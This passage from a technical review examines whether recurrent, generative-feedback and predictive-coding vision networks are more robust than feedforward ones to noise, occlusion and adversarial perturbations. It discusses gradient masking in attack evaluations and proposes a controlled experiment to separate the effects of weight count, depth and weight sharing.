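The recurrent network performed better in every comparison, but its advantage was small on household objects, the most realistic pictures. Recurrence also helped less with clutter than with fragments. Increasing the number of overlapping digits from three to five added about ten points of error for both networks in the table.

Both groups used the same training pictures for all networks and tried to match the number of weights. Recurrent connections add weights, so they gave the feedforward controls more or larger filters. The closest match in the study by Spoerer and colleagues is between a feedforward network with larger filters (26,794 weights) and a recurrent one with only lateral connections (28,330). With 50 fragments, the feedforward network got 29.6% wrong and the recurrent one 11.1%. On household objects, the feedforward network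 in the table did worse than the recurrent one despite having more weights.

None of these studies matched the recurrent networks and their controls for depth. Over four steps, the network with both kinds of connection applies eight layers in a row, while the controls apply two. Its units also draw on a larger part of the picture, because each step passes on information from neighbouring units. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that larger filters helped their control for the same reason. But larger filters did not help in Ernst and colleagues' digit scenes, so a wider view is probably not the whole explanation. Ernst and colleagues also found that, over the four steps, the network's internal response to an occluded digit moved closer to its response to the target alone, relative to its responses to the occluders alone.

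The gain on noise surprised Spoerer and colleagues, who had expected none because adding independent noise to a picture does not change which linear filter best detects a fixed feature. If a typical picture had the error rates in the table and the decision boundaries were flat, the nearest error would be about 1.4 times as far away for the recurrent network. Spoerer and colleagues ran no attacks that could test this.

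Hartmann (2018), in *Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks*, used noisy image sequences instead of still pictures. Each training sequence repeated one CIFAR-10 picture 26 times, with fresh noise and a small random shift in every frame. The recurrent network had a third as many channels per layer as the feedforward one, so the two had roughly the same number of weights. For a fair comparison, Hartmann multiplied the feedforward network's class probabilities across frames, the right way to combine independent observations. The feedforward network did better on clear sequences, with about 85% accuracy, but the recurrent one did far better in heavy noise.

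This benefit differs from the one on still pictures because every new frame brings new information. Averaging 26 frames with independent noise cuts that noise about fivefold, but it won't remove a perturbation that an attacker repeats in every frame. Hartmann speculated that recurrence might also protect against attacks, but left the test to future work.

### Attacking through the time steps

An attack on a recurrent network has to target the answer the network finally gives. A network with two units shows what happens otherwise. Its picture consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and at each step

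$$a_t = x_1 + b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = x_2 + b_{t-1}, \qquad b_0 = 0.$$

The network runs for four steps and gives the right label if $a_4$ is above zero. Unrolling it gives

$$a_1 = x_1, \quad a_2 = x_1 + x_2, \quad a_3 = x_1 + 2x_2, \quad a_4 = x_1 + 3x_2.$$

On a clean picture with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the score is 1 at every step, so the recurrence seems to do nothing. An attacker who follows the gradient of the first pass changes only $x_1$, although $x_2$ has three times as much influence on the final answer.

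| Steps the attacker takes into account | Direction of the perturbation | l2 length needed to change the final label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ only | 1.00 |
| 2 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally | 0.35 |
| 4 | $x_2$ three times as much as $x_1$ | 0.32 |

The boundary was 1.00 away after a single step, so recurrence has made this network easier to fool. With a budget of 0.33, only an attacker who knows the number of steps succeeds. A tester who attacked only the first pass would overestimate the distance to the nearest error by a factor of three.

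The same applies to networks that control when they stop computing. The stopping rule is part of the classifier, so the attack has to account for it.

In real networks the gradient through all the steps can also fail. If a network settles into a stable state, each step may shrink the effect of a change in the input. If each of 20 steps shrinks the gradient by a factor of 1,000, only $10^{-60}$ of it remains, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, though the network may still be easy to fool. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) describes a network that settles for 20 steps into a stored prototype of a digit. Settling improved its recognition of distorted digits at all but the mildest level of distortion, although it did worse on three of the nine kinds of distortion. The network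 also turned a nine with an open loop into a four.

Randomness is another obstacle, because some brain-inspired networks add noise to their own signals. If the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 1, a single measurement has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 1,000 measurements has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who doesn't average will mistake the noise for robustness.

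### Generative feedback

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built a network that checks its own guess. It works as follows:

1. Classify the picture in an ordinary forward pass.
2. Run a generative network backwards from the guessed label to produce the internal features that such a picture should have.
3. Move the actual features part of the way towards the generated ones.
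4. Classify again from the adjusted features, and repeat.

They showed examples in which the feedback restored blurred and noisy images, but reported no accuracy on degraded images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. All the networks had adversarial training. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on slightly changed pictures, so it doesn't need usable derivatives.

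| Attack | Feedforward network | Feedback network, last step | Feedback network, average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD through all steps | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA through all steps | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

Huang and colleagues report a gain of 6.6 points for the last step, based on the lowest figure in each column. They deserve credit for running several attacks, but the figures suggest that the true gain is smaller.

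PGD through all recurrent steps should be at least as strong as PGD on the first pass, because it could use the same perturbations. But it is six points weaker against the averaged version, and in another configuration it left 67.4% accuracy where the first-pass attack left 45.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their network containing operations without a usable derivative, so the attack has to approximate the gradient, and to unrolling, which makes the network several times deeper. Athalye and colleagues described both among the causes of gradient masking.

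The SPSA results point the same way. On the feedforward network, SPSA is far weaker than PGD, leaving 66.6% accuracy where PGD leaves 42.3%. At the last step of the feedback network, the two attacks through all steps are almost equal, with SPSA leaving 51.5% and PGD 49.4%. PGD is probably performing well below its usual strength there, although SPSA may simply suit this network better. If PGD is underperforming, a more accurate gradient might push accuracy below 48.9%, and possibly below the feedforward network's 42.3%.

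The lowest accuracy in a column is an average over all images for a single attack. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so applying that rule here would give the same or a lower accuracy.

Even a real gain might not be due to recurrence, because the feedback network was trained with extra loss terms that pushed the features generated from attacked images towards those of the clean ones. The comparison lacks the natural control, a feedforward network trained with a similar penalty.

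### Predictive-coding feedback

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and corrects itself by the error. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added such feedback to two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the forward weights and trained the feedback weights to reconstruct each layer's activity on clean images. At each time step, the activity $e_n$ of layer $n$ becomes

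$$\beta\,(\text{input from below}) + \lambda\,(\text{prediction from above}) + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n - \alpha\,\nabla(\text{prediction error}).$$

The default values were 0.8 for $\beta$, 0.1 for $\lambda$ and 0.01 for $\alpha$. At step zero the network is identical to the original one, so any change at later steps comes from the feedback and not from different forward weights. This makes the comparison better controlled than the others.

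Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose over the time steps, with a small loss on clean images. On ImageNet-C, the default settings reduced errors on several kinds of noise, but the average over all 19 corruptions that Choksi and colleagues tested improved only after they tuned the settings. For a third type of network, ResNet, they could always find settings that helped with any one type of noise, but had trouble finding one set that helped with all types.

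Alamia, Choksi and Mozafari (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, used an optimiser to choose the network's settings for corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The stronger the noise, the more the network relied on predictions from higher layers. The best amount of feedback therefore depends on the damage, which isn't known in advance when a network is in use.

Choksi and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network labelled correctly at every time step, using two iterative gradient attacks, one of them PGD from random starting points. On 100 pictures they also ran HopSkipJump, which needs no gradients. On average, fewer attacks succeeded at later steps than at step zero, though not in every case. The HopSkipJump result makes gradient masking a less likely explanation, but 100 pictures and one network are a small test.

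All these attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the network gave one particular wrong label. This is much harder than causing just any error, as Ford and colleagues' attacks on a panda image showed. The plots also show success rates relative to the feedforward network, which can hide a very low starting point. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best defences.

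Of the designs here, this one gives the best evidence that a single recurrent mechanism can improve robustness to both natural degradation and attacks. The improvement against attacks is probably too small to be useful.

### Brain-like networks without recurrence

Resemblance to the brain can also help without recurrence. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) describes a feedforward network trained with an extra loss term that ties its internal signals to recorded neural activity. The network resisted weak and moderate FGSM attacks better than an ordinary network did, though FGSM is itself a weak attack method. Training with shuffled neural data gave similar accuracy on clean images but less resistance, so the match between images and recordings seems to matter.

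Other networks have a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, but Hoak and colleagues could not run AutoAttack on them. None of the attacks described above on recurrent or feedback networks used AutoAttack either.

### The unrolling argument

Unrolling a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps gives a feedforward network with the same output for every input. The two networks therefore make errors on the same inputs and are equally robust to natural degradation and to worst-case perturbations, so recurrence itself adds no robustness that a feedforward network cannot have.

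The argument is only that a robust feedforward network exists, not that training would find it. The recurrent network with both kinds of connection in the study by Spoerer and colleagues has 37,546 weights. Unrolled over four steps, with a separate set of weights for each step, it would have about 122,000. With the extra weights, the unrolled network could learn something quite different, and it might need more data to do as well.

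Defenders of recurrence can therefore reply that sharing weights changes what a network learns. The same operation has to be useful at every step, which favours gradual correction of the kind that Ernst and colleagues observed. A recurrent network can also vary its depth, running for more steps on harder pictures. *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* makes this point about biological vision. Hartmann trained on 26 frames and tested on 51. A feedforward network of fixed depth would need extra layers or a separate rule for combining frames to do this.

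However, flexible depth depends on training. Choksi and colleagues found that an earlier predictive-coding network, which its developers had trained to be right at the last step, did poorly at all previous steps. Spoerer and colleagues avoided this by penalising errors at every step.

These replies are good reasons to expect recurrent networks to cope better with occlusion and noise for a given number of weights, but they give no particular reason to expect the smallest perturbation that causes an error to be larger. Training on clean or degraded images doesn't search for that perturbation, whether or not the network is recurrent.

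### An experiment that could separate the causes

To credit recurrence with robustness to both degraded and attacked images, researchers would need to rule out extra weights, extra depth and differences in training. They could train each of the networks below several times, using the same pictures and the same loss. The network sizes are based on the digit networks of Spoerer and colleagues, but the test should use photographs.

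| Network | Weights | Layers in a row | If it matches the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, four steps | 37,546 | 8 | |
| Feedforward, wider | about 37,500 | 2 | The number of weights explains the gain |
| Feedforward, deeper | about 37,500 | 8 | Depth explains the gain |
| Unrolled, separate weights for each step | about 122,000 | 8 | The gain doesn't need shared weights |

Each network would then be tested on corrupted, occluded and attacked versions of the same pictures. The attacks should include one that uses exact gradients through every recurrent step, one that makes its perturbations on the first pass, and one that uses no gradients. A network should count as robust on a picture only if every attack fails. The attacks should be run at several perturbation budgets, including very small ones, to avoid a floor effect.

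A second test would vary the strength of the recurrent connections in one trained network, as $\lambda$ allows in the predictive-coding networks. Weakening the connections may also lower clean accuracy, so the comparison should use pictures whose clean versions the network labels correctly at every setting. If weaker connections increase errors on degraded pictures and shrink the smallest successful perturbation, recurrence contributes to both kinds of robustness. If only the errors on degraded pictures increase, recurrence helps with natural degradation but not against attacks.
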